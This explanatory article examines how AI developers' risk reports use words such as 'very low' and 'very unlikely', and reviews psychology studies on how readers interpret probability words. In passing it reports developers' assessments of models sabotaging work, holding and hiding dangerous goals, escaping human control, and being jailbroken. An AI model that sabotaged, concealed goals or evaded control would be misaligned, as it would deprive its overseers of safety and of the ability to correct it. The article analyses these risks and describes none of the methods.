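# Calibrated Probability Words in AI Risk Statements

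## What is a calibrated probability word?

A probability word is a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is, such as "unlikely", "almost certain" or "a remote chance". It becomes a calibrated probability word when an organisation publishes a fixed numerical range for it and the organisation's writers keep to that range. The published list of words and ranges is called a scale, and each word's range is called its band. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has such a scale, as do United States intelligence agencies.

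The companies that build the most capable AI models also use probability words, mainly to describe the danger that remains after their safety measures are in place. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" that models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, would act on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of danger from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can't tell how large that increase is without knowing what "very low" and "low" mean.

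Such statements appear mostly in system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report assesses the catastrophic risk from a developer's models together with their safeguards. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead of one per model.

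Both kinds of document refer to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for models that can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. In August 2026, the company tightened its security because it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the higher of its two thresholds for cyberattack (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A threshold describes what a model can do, not how probable a disaster is given that ability and the safeguards. Writers usually express that probability in words.

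### What one sentence leaves open

Two careful people could both accept a seemingly clear statement, such as the invented example "It is very unlikely that this model will contribute to a catastrophe," and still disagree about most of what matters.

In ordinary English, "very unlikely" might mean a probability of one in ten or one in ten thousand, and even official scales differ. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines it as 5 to 20% in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines it as 0 to 10%. A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale but not on the climate scale, and a 2% chance is "very unlikely" only on the climate scale.

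The event that a probability word refers to also varies between documents. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with that law and others, uses nearly the same threshold. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic considers still larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and states that it is not adopting any legal definition.

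An accident that killed sixty people could thus be a catastrophe under Californian law but fall far short of the harms that either company's policy mainly addresses. Roughly speaking, every event that meets Anthropic's definition also meets California's, so a catastrophe in California's sense should be at least as probable as one in Anthropic's, and may be much more probable. A developer could truthfully call a catastrophe "very unlikely" in Anthropic's sense and still be wrong to call it that in California's.

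"Contribute" is a loose word too. California's legislators wrote "materially contribute" and excluded harm from information easily available elsewhere. Anthropic examined eight pathways in its February 2026 risk report, including hidden weaknesses in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and sabotage of decisions inside major governments. In several of these, the catastrophe would come long after the model's own act, if at all.

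The probability of contributing to a catastrophe can therefore be very different from the probability of causing one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of committing sabotage that would raise the chance of a later catastrophe by ten percentage points. The chance of a contribution is 5%, but the model adds only half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). The invented sentence could refer to either number.

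The sentence also doesn't specify a time period. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, and each year is independent of the last, then the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Lengthening the period from one year to five changes the term on the IPCC's scale from "very unlikely" to "about as likely as not", although the underlying danger is the same. ODNI asks analysts to give an outcome's nature, timing and likelihood. With an AI model, the choice of period isn't obvious. It might be the months until the next risk report, the model's whole time in service, or the indefinite future in which a stolen copy could still be running.

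A risk estimate may assume that the safeguards work, that nobody steals the model, and that the company keeps restricting who can use it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% if the safeguards hold and 30% if they fail, and that there is a 10% chance they fail. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A developer that quoted 1% would be giving the chance of catastrophe only for the case in which its safeguards hold. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise IPCC authors to consider judging causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

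Finally, the reader can't tell from the sentence how good the evidence is. The claim could rest on a year of close observation or on a hunch.

A published scale would settle only the probability. The writer would still have to specify the event, the period, the assumptions and the evidence, and a precise probability range is of little use if the event is vague.

### Likelihood, confidence, severity and remaining risk

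Likelihood is how probable a writer judges an event to be. Confidence is how well founded that judgement is, given the quality, amount and agreement of the evidence. People often confuse the two, partly because a sentence like "I'm fairly confident it won't happen" can express either.

Two coins show the difference between likelihood and confidence. Someone has tossed the first coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. Nobody has tossed the second, which comes from a shop that sells trick coins, some weighted towards heads and just as many towards tails. The best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for either coin, but confidence in that estimate is high for the first coin and low for the second.

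The difference affects how much each estimate changes with new evidence, such as ten tosses of each coin that all come up heads. If every degree of bias was equally probable before any tosses, a standard formula gives the new estimate as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). For the untested coin that is 11/12, or about 92%. For the tested coin it is 5,011/10,012, which is still 50% to the nearest tenth of a point. Low confidence is therefore partly a warning that the estimate may soon change a lot.

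Two claims can also differ in likelihood but have the same level of confidence. A well-tested die has about a 17% chance of landing on six and about an 83% chance of landing on another number, and the evidence for both figures is equally good.

Similarly, two AI developers might both call the same harm "very unlikely", one after watching its model in use for a year and the other after two weeks of laboratory tests. The second developer's judgement is much more likely to be different in six months.

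Both official scales have rules that separate likelihood from confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know, as a writer may be tempted to do with the untested coin. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, describes how senior readers were confused when they saw the two together.

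Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its severity, or how bad it would be if it happened, so a statement about risk is not quite a statement about probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths both come to ten deaths on average, but few people would describe them in the same words. When a developer writes that a risk is "very low", the phrase comes close to meaning "very improbable" only if the severity is already fixed, for example because the document covers only catastrophes. Readers who know the IPCC's climate reports may also misread the phrase, because "very low" and "low" are the bottom two levels of the IPCC's confidence scale, where they indicate weak or disputed evidence rather than a small danger.

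Remaining risk, often called residual risk, is the risk left once safeguards are counted. Anthropic describes it as the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". A highly capable model with strong safeguards might have the same remaining risk as a weak model with none. If somebody found a way around the safeguards, the assessment of the capable model could quickly become wrong, while the assessment of the weak model would still hold.

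Remaining risk is also an absolute quantity, unlike marginal risk, which is a developer's risk relative to the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even where its own addition to the total is fairly small. When another developer describes a risk as "low", a reader would want to know whether it means absolute or marginal risk.

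### Two senses of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" has two meanings here, which are easy to confuse. In the first sense, an organisation calibrates its vocabulary by deciding which numbers go with which words. The IPCC's phrase "calibrated language" has this sense.

The other meaning concerns track records, and a plainer name for it is accuracy of forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days when she forecasts a 10% chance of rain, on about 70% of the days when she forecasts 70%, and so on.

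A shared definition of a probability word doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, and forecasts can be accurate without one. Suppose analysts adopt ODNI's scale and label a hundred possible events "very unlikely", meaning 5 to 20%. If forty of the events then happen, the analysts were badly wrong, even though readers knew exactly what they meant. Now suppose a doctor who has never seen a scale says "I doubt it" only about illnesses that turn out to be present one time in ten. Her forecasts are accurate, but a new patient can't tell whether "I doubt it" means one in ten or one in a thousand.

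A scale that translates probability words into numbers lets people test verbal forecasts against events, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*. ODNI gives much the same reason for asking analysts to write clearly. Without a numerical range, a forecaster whose "unlikely" events keep happening can always reply that he never specified how unlikely they were.

Even this check is weak for catastrophes, because there are so few cases to count. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the probability of a decade without one is about 90%; if the chance is 0.1% a year, it is about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do very little to show which estimate was right. Developers could build a record by forecasting smaller, more frequent events, such as whether anyone will defeat a particular safeguard within six months, but a good record would be only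 indirect evidence about their judgement of catastrophes. A scale could therefore give readers shared meanings long before anyone could show that the judgements behind the words were accurate.

A scale might not achieve even that. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, describes the panel's calibrated language as so specialised that it is a barrier for readers who lack the necessary knowledge. Someone who never looks up the bands will interpret "very unlikely" as they always have.

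This raises two questions about the words in AI risk statements. Do different people interpret "very unlikely" or "very low" in roughly the same way when no scale is given? If not, would a published scale with fixed bands make their interpretations more similar and show them more clearly how much uncertainty remains?

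## Which words do AI developers use for remaining risk?

AI developers describe remaining risk in several ways, and only some of their terms are probability words. "Very unlikely" describes the likelihood of an event, "very low risk" describes an amount of risk, and "substantial uncertainty" describes a level of confidence. When OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical", it means that the model has reached one of the company's capability thresholds.

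Anthropic rates remaining risk directly. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covers sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, meaning dangerous actions the model takes on its own. The *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, covers the same danger from Claude Opus 4.6. The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), from the same month, covers all the company's models and adds three threats: automated research that upsets the balance of power or escapes human control, attacks with known chemical or biological weapons, and attacks with new ones.

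OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model in a system card (OpenAI (2026)) and in a shorter summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview*. Other developers may choose their words differently. The main wordings in these five documents are:

| What it expresses | Wording | Developer and document | Date | What it describes | Definition beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of risk | "very low, but not completely negligible" | Anthropic, pilot report | October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 | No "significant risk" |
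| Amount of risk | "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report | February 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | No "significant risk" |
| Amount of risk | "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic, Risk Report | February 2026 | Sabotage; known weapons | None |
| Amount of risk | "very low" | Anthropic, Risk Report | February 2026 | Automated research | None |
| Amount of risk and confidence | "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Anthropic, Risk Report | February 2026 | New weapons | None |
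| Likelihood | "relatively unlikely" | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report | February 2026 | A model trained by current methods has consistent, dangerous goals | None |
| Likelihood | "very unlikely" | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 report | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 is able to hide such goals | None |
| Likelihood | "highly unlikely" | Anthropic, Risk Report | February 2026 | Someone develops and uses a new weapon | None |
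| Confidence | "moderately confident" | Anthropic, pilot report | October 2025 | Opus 4 has no consistent, dangerous goals | None |
| Threshold verdict | "Critical" | OpenAI, system card | September 2026 | Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Two written conditions |
| Comparison | "significantly safer" | OpenAI, safety overview | 2026 | Astra's responses in higher-risk scenarios | Better responses than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model |

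### "Low risk" does not mean "low probability"

In a footnote to the Risk Report, Anthropic describes "expected" damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all potential harms. On this measure, "low risk" describes expected damages rather than probability, and the less probable of two threats can be the greater risk. For example, if a new pathogen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people and a chemical attack has a 1 in 50 chance of killing a thousand, the expected deaths are 1,000 from the pathogen and 20 from the attack. The pathogen is the greater risk, although it is twenty times less probable.

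Anthropic's ratings show the difference between a risk level and a probability. Anthropic considers the development and use of a new chemical or biological weapon "highly unlikely", because somebody would have to fund an illegal programme, succeed in designing the weapon, and then release it. Yet it rates this threat "low", the highest of its four ratings, and the other three are all some form of "very low". Part of the reason is probably the potential damage, since Anthropic writes that it gives the threat priority "despite the low likelihood" because the harm could be so great. The poor state of the evidence may be another part. A reader who translated the four ratings straight into probabilities would conclude that a new weapon was the most probable of the four catastrophes, which Anthropic never claims.

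In a similar case in the pilot report, Anthropic thought that Opus 4 was more likely to cause a significant incident by leaking the company's confidential information than in any other way it considered. But it expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways would. It had no confident ranking of the pathways when it considered likelihood and severity together.

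Anthropic also rates different quantities for different threats. For sabotage and automated research, it rates the risk "of" a catastrophe, which most readers would take to mean the chance that one happens. For known weapons, it rates its models' "contribution to catastrophic risk", which is how much they add to a risk that already exists. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 2% without AI and 2.1% with it, "very low" might fairly describe the added 0.1 percentage points, even for someone who would never call 2% very low.

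Anthropic adds that each of its four ratings holds for both marginal and absolute risk. It uses "absolute risk" here to mean the whole industry's risk if every developer had similar models and practices. That would normally differ from the marginal risk. If each of five developers independently posed a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, so a word that fits both figures has to cover a fairly wide range.

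### Are the ratings consistent?

In the summary table of its Risk Report, Anthropic uses three wordings for four threats. It rates the risk from sabotage and from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", from automated research as "very low", and from new weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In the sentence after the table, it describes risks as "low for each of our priority threat models".

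This is consistent if "low" means "low or lower". The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap in this way. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". Anthropic doesn't explain whether its terms overlap, but its table suggests they don't, since "low" there seems to mark new weapons as a bigger risk than the rest.

Automated research is also the only threat whose risk Anthropic calls "very low" without adding "but not negligible", and it is hard to know whether the omission matters. Anthropic may think this risk is negligible, or smaller than the risk of sabotage, or it may have just left the phrase out. In its chapter on automated research, it calls the risk "low" when it discusses the model's abilities, "very low" in the overall assessment, and "low" again when it discusses its other models.

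METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that chapter and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). This is a criticism of the argument, and the risk could still be very low. But the rating was the only one of the four with no qualification, so readers couldn't have guessed from the wording that an outside reviewer would find it poorly supported.

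In the pilot report, Anthropic rates the overall risk of sabotage "very low", but it also writes that several of the threats that make up this risk have "similar but low levels of absolute risk". If "low" means more risk than "very low", each of these threats carries more risk than the overall figure that includes it. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic used "low" loosely, for any small risk.

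Reviewers and journalists also switch between "low" and "very low". The summary of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the risk from Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 as "low", but the conclusions describe the risk from Opus 4 as "very low" and extend that judgement to Opus 4.1. When Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported it as low, but not negligible. Six months later, Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, and the only difference from the old rating was the removal of "very". Someone who had read only the earlier article would have thought the rating was already "low".

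### Degrees of "unlikely"

Anthropic uses true probability words mainly for the steps in its arguments. The February Risk Report uses six grades for the improbable side alone: "relatively unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "fairly unlikely", "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely". ODNI's scale has three. Six grades could be useful if readers knew their order, but it's unclear whether a "fairly unlikely" event is more or less probable than a "somewhat unlikely" one. "Relatively unlikely" is even harder to place because Anthropic doesn't specify what the comparison is with.

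"Very low" causes a similar problem when Anthropic uses it for both a chance and a risk. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the chance that the model has consistent, dangerous goals as "very low", and in the next paragraph it describes the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage the same way. The two probabilities are unlikely to be equal, because a model with such goals would still have to get past the company's safeguards and do serious damage. If the chance of the goals were 2%, and a model with those goals had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, which is one-twentieth of the chance of the goals.

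"Plausible" has at least two uses. Anthropic describes the steps towards a new weapon as individually "unlikely" and, in the next sentence, as "plausible", which here can only mean something like "possible enough to take seriously". In its chapter on sabotage, Anthropic would consider serious harm "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight. Here "highly plausible" looks like the opposite of "very unlikely", and a reader could easily take it to mean "probable".

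Anthropic's confidence words can also be read as statements of likelihood. In the pilot report, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, dangerous goals. This could mean that Anthropic thought the claim was, say, 80% likely to be true, or that it thought the claim was almost certainly true but had only moderately good evidence.

The rating for new weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", separates the amount of risk from the confidence in the estimate more clearly. Readers can see that the estimate could be badly wrong, but not how wrong, or whether Anthropic thinks the true risk is more likely to be above "low" than below it.

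### Which terms have definitions?

Anthropic briefly explains what it means by "very low but not negligible". At the start of the Opus 4.6 report, it argues that the model "does not pose a significant risk" of sabotage, and in the same paragraph calls the overall risk very low but not negligible. It made both claims in the pilot report too. METR treated the two claims as equivalent, writing that the risk was very low but not negligible "in the sense that" the models posed no significant risk.

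This gloss adds only a little information. It puts the risk somewhere between negligible and significant, but gives no number for either limit. "Significant" can also mean "more than negligible", in which case the two claims would contradict each other. Anthropic presumably means something more like "large enough to change what we ought to do". That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so people could agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about whether that is very low or intolerable. Readers can't tell from the gloss whether Anthropic thinks the chance is anywhere near 1%.

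The February Anthropic report gives no numerical bands for its ratings or for the various grades of "unlikely". A footnote comes closest, giving an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large increase". The increase is proportional, so its size depends on the starting point. A 50% increase could take the chance from 0.1% to 0.15%, or from 10% to 15%.

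Anthropic does use numbers for narrower questions. It asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a better than 50% chance that improved tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none of them thought so. It also repeats an earlier forecast about universal jailbreaks, methods of getting round a model's safeguards on a whole subject. It expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Anthropic now calls them "rare", and the forecast gives readers some idea of what that means. Readers can also compare the forecast with events, as Anthropic did when it reported that it knew of no such jailbreak in the previous six months or more.

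OpenAI defines its main term much more fully. Its *Path to Astra* defines a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Two experts could still disagree about what counts as "many" or "well-defended", but this definition gives them far more guidance than "very low" does.

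The Critical level is a capability threshold, so it doesn't describe the remaining risk. OpenAI released Astra widely after finding that it had reached that level.

OpenAI's phrase "significantly safer" means that Astra responds better than an earlier model, but it doesn't specify how much danger is left. If the chance of some harm halved, it could have gone from 10% to 5% or from 0.01% to 0.005%. "Catastrophic risk" may also mean different things in the company's two frameworks, partly because OpenAI expects its Preparedness Framework to change as its practices do.

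Anthropic has given reasons for not stating a probability. In the pilot report, it did not believe the pathways to catastrophe were "sufficiently well understood" for it to reach a consensus on a precise estimate. In February 2026, it again had no consensus on a specific likelihood of harm from automated research. Bowman and colleagues also say they chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they weren't claiming to have reduced the risk to a level fixed in advance. Anthropic formalised its threat model for misalignment in an August 2026 risk report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* discusses.

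Lack of consensus is a good reason not to publish a precise figure, but a weaker reason not to define "very low" as a probability range. For example, two colleagues who estimate a risk at 0.1% and 3% can still agree that it is below 5%.

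## How differently do people read the same probability word?

When a developer calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" without defining the term, readers have to supply their own definition. Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how much these definitions differ, using medical advice, intelligence reports, climate science and phrases without context. No published experiment seems to have tested AI developers' wordings, such as "very low but not negligible", so any claim about how people read them is an inference from how people read other sentences.

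### How far apart are readers?

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average numerical meanings that people in 20 studies gave to 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly from study to study, even though the instructions and contexts differed. Mosteller and Youtz took this as a sign that the expressions might be suitable for fixed definitions.

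Stable averages don't mean that individuals agree, though. If half of every group read a word as 1% and the other half as 19%, every study would report an average of 10%, even though nobody read the word that way. Something like this may happen with "possible", which Mosteller and Youtz singled out because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Some readers may take it to mean only "not impossible", and others a middling chance. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a similar problem among 240 intelligence analysts. Their most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, but only 53% of them answered within ten percentage points of that. For "serious possibility", the answers had two separate peaks.

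Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from 0 or 100%. If "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%, and if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. Nobody has shown that this also holds for "low risk" and "very low risk".

A much larger set of individual answers comes from an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, in which 5,174 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated each phrase's median and the range that holds the middle 80% of answers. The last column below is the top of that range divided by the bottom.

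| Phrase | Median reading | Middle 80% of readings | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 10 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 20 |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% | 20 |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% | 30 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 6 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 4 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 1 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 3.2 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 1.4 |
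| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 1.3 |

"Realistic possibility" has the widest range in percentage points. It is also an official term in the United Kingdom, defined as 40 to 50% according to Kucharski, and the median reader's estimate fell outside that band.

For catastrophes, the ratio between two readings of a phrase matters more than the difference in percentage points. If an attack would kill 10,000 people, a 1% chance of it means 100 expected deaths and a 20% chance means 2,000. Both are ordinary readings of "highly unlikely", the phrase Anthropic used for the development and use of a new chemical or biological weapon. The range for "highly likely" is almost as wide in percentage points, but a reader at the top of it expects only about a quarter more deaths than a reader at the bottom. Proportionally, readers therefore disagree most about low-probability phrases, which are the ones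 developers use most.

The quiz has some weaknesses. The participants were volunteers, mostly educated native speakers of English. A few may have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", so Kucharski drops the most extreme answers from his own analysis, as he explains in *CAPphrase*, a page on the methods. Rounding is a bigger problem for rare events. More than half the answers were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five. Someone who answers in fives and tens can't show whether they take "highly unlikely" to mean one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, so people could disagree about phrases for low probabilities even more than their answers suggest.

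Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people, most of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each statement, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. The other three could also see ODNI's bands, one through a link to a table, one by moving the mouse over the word, and one in brackets in the sentence.

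People who saw only the words gave a best estimate inside the official band 59% of the time. The link raised this to 64%, the mouse-over note to 65%, and the brackets to 82%. The link had a small effect partly because fewer than half of the people who had it ever clicked it, and those who did looked at the table for about two of the eight statements.

Wintle and colleagues also measured how far each participant's whole range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of about 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with brackets.

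This measure is a little unfair to precise readers. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that a person who reads "even chance" as 45 to 55% scores only 50% against a band of 40 to 60%, even though their whole range lies inside it. When Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that doesn't penalise precision, agreement was higher in every format, but the formats had the same effect.

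### Membership functions

A single best estimate doesn't show that a word fits some probabilities better than others. Most people would call a 5% chance "very unlikely" without hesitation, accept the phrase for 12%, and reject it for 40%. Psychologists describe this with a membership function, which scores how well the word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

Suppose a reader thinks that "very unlikely" could mean anything from 1% to 20% and that 5% is the best example. The simplest membership function rises linearly from 0 at 1% to 1 at 5%, then falls linearly to 0 at 20%. The score is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5 at 3% and (20 − 10) / (20 − 5) ≈ 0.67 at 10%.

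Suppose the same reader thinks "unlikely" covers 10 to 35%, with 20% as the best example. As the probability rises from 10 to 20%, "very unlikely" fits less well and "unlikely" fits better. The two scores are equal where (20 − p) / 15 = (p − 10) / 10, which gives p = 14%. Both terms score 0.4 there, so neither is a good description. "Very unlikely" is the better choice below 14%, and "unlikely" is better above it.

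Wintle and colleagues built functions of this kind from the answers of 809 people who saw the phrases without any sentence around them. They averaged the functions and used the points where the averages crossed to estimate where the public would put the borders between words. The results were fairly close to ODNI's scale in the middle, but at the ends people gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than ODNI does and "almost certainly" a lower one. If readers treat developers' strongest reassurances the same way, they will tend to think the danger is greater than the developer meant.

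A published scale replaces a gradual change in fit with a sharp cutoff. For the invented reader, "very unlikely" fits less and less well as the probability rises from 5 to 20%. On ODNI's scale, the phrase fits 19% completely and 21% not at all. This cutoff is artificial, but it is the same for the writer and the reader.

### Do people read the word differently when the event is worse?

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the meaning of a probability word depends partly on the event it describes. In one of their experiments, which Patt and Schrag describe in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people imagined a doctor telling them their chance of getting warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. The doctor used the same words each time, such as "slight chance", and participants estimated the probability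 the doctor had in mind. They gave higher probabilities for more severe conditions. Weber and Hilton suggested that worry might draw attention to the higher probabilities a phrase could cover.

The severity effect may extend beyond medicine. Wintle and colleagues cite Harris and Corner's work on environmental risks as part of the evidence that how people read a probability word depends on how serious the consequences are.

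If the severity effect applies to AI, people would read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. A person who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% in "It is very unlikely that this model will be offline tomorrow" might take it to mean 10% in "It is very unlikely that this model will contribute to a catastrophe." A developer that used the phrase to mean 5% would then alarm this reader more than it intended. This is an inference, and an AI catastrophe differs from skin cancer in ways that could matter. For example, the patient in the experiment is thinking about their own body.

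Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, offer a different explanation of the severity effect. People often use probability words to be polite. "You might be misinformed" can be a gentle way of telling someone they are wrong, and in that case "might" doesn't express much doubt. If listeners expect doctors to break bad news gently, they may hear "you will possibly go deaf" as a tactful version of "you will go deaf".

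To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked people in France to imagine their family doctor had said they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each of ten probabilities, from 10 to 100%, matched what the doctor thought, which gave a membership function for each illness. They then said whether they thought the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or tact. The analysis covered the 810 people who did not think insomnia was the worse news.

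The functions peaked at 59% on average for insomnia and 67% for deafness. Only 17% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness:

| How participants understood "possibly" | Average peak, insomnia | Average peak, deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

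Within each of the first two rows, severity made little difference. The overall average rose because more people switched to the tactful interpretation. If only 17% had chosen that interpretation for deafness, the average peak would have been about 0.83 × 55% + 0.17 × 74%, or 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. Severity had practically no effect on the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both illnesses, whose peaks were 57% and 56%.

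This is good but not conclusive evidence that politeness matters. Participants chose an interpretation after rating the probabilities, so a person who had already given deafness a high number might have picked "tactful" to explain that number. The experiment also covered only one word. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspect that "probable" is a less natural way of being tactful than "possible", and "very unlikely" may be even less natural.

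A doctor may soften a statement to spare a patient's feelings, while the writer of a risk report would probably do so to protect the company's reputation. But the effect on a suspicious reader could be much the same. Someone who thinks companies say "very low" to avoid saying "moderate" will read the phrase as a higher probability, perhaps a much higher one, than someone who takes it as a sincere estimate. If so, trust in the developer would affect what people take the words to mean as well as whether they believe them.

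### How common is the event?

If a forecaster in London says rain is "possible" tomorrow, most people will think of a higher probability than if a forecaster in the Sahara says it. People interpret the word using the base rate, which here is how often they know it rains in each place.

Wallsten and colleagues tested this effect in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*. In one study, professional weather forecasters interpreted forecasts about medical situations. In the other, students read pairs of similar forecasts about events that a separate group had already judged more or less probable. People read the same term as a higher probability when the event's base rate was higher. The effect was strong for neutral terms such as "possible" and higher ones such as "usually". It may be weaker for low terms such as "unlikely", where there is less room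 for a reading to fall.

Weber and Hilton found that base rate, as well as severity, affects how people read probability words. The two effects can oppose each other, since severe illnesses are often rarer than mild ones. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither explained, so a list of known causes will not fully predict how people read a new kind of sentence.

There is no agreed base rate for an AI catastrophe. One reader may reason that no AI model has ever caused a catastrophe and take "very unlikely" to mean one in ten thousand. Another, who expects advanced AI to end badly, may take the same phrase to mean 15%. The base rate effect would therefore lower the readings of people who were already relaxed about AI and raise those of people who were already worried, and each could conclude that the developer agreed with them. Given the results of Wallsten and colleagues,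 the effect would presumably be stronger for "plausible" and "possible" than for "very unlikely".

Printing a number wouldn't remove this effect entirely. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked how certain the events seemed, using scales without numbers. The answers still depended on the context. In an experiment that Patt and Schrag describe, people chose weaker words, such as "quite unlikely", for a traveller's chance of catching malaria when the destination was Honolulu than when it was Calcutta. When later asked to recall the number, those who had read about Calcutta remembered a higher one.

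### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Readers seem to agree less about negative words such as "unlikely" than about positive ones such as "likely". In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, best estimates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

To study the difference more closely, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed an experiment in which 223 people interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. They compared three sentences that contained "very likely" with three that contained "very unlikely". Without definitions, the average best estimate was 81% for "very likely" and 35% for "very unlikely", rather than the 19% that would mirror 81%.

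Answers have more room to vary in both directions when their average is nearer the middle of the scale, so the higher average could explain some of the extra spread. Smithson and colleagues used a statistical model that separates the average from the spread, and the negative wording still produced less agreement. In three of the four groups, about a quarter of participants thought "very unlikely" could mean a probability above 80%.

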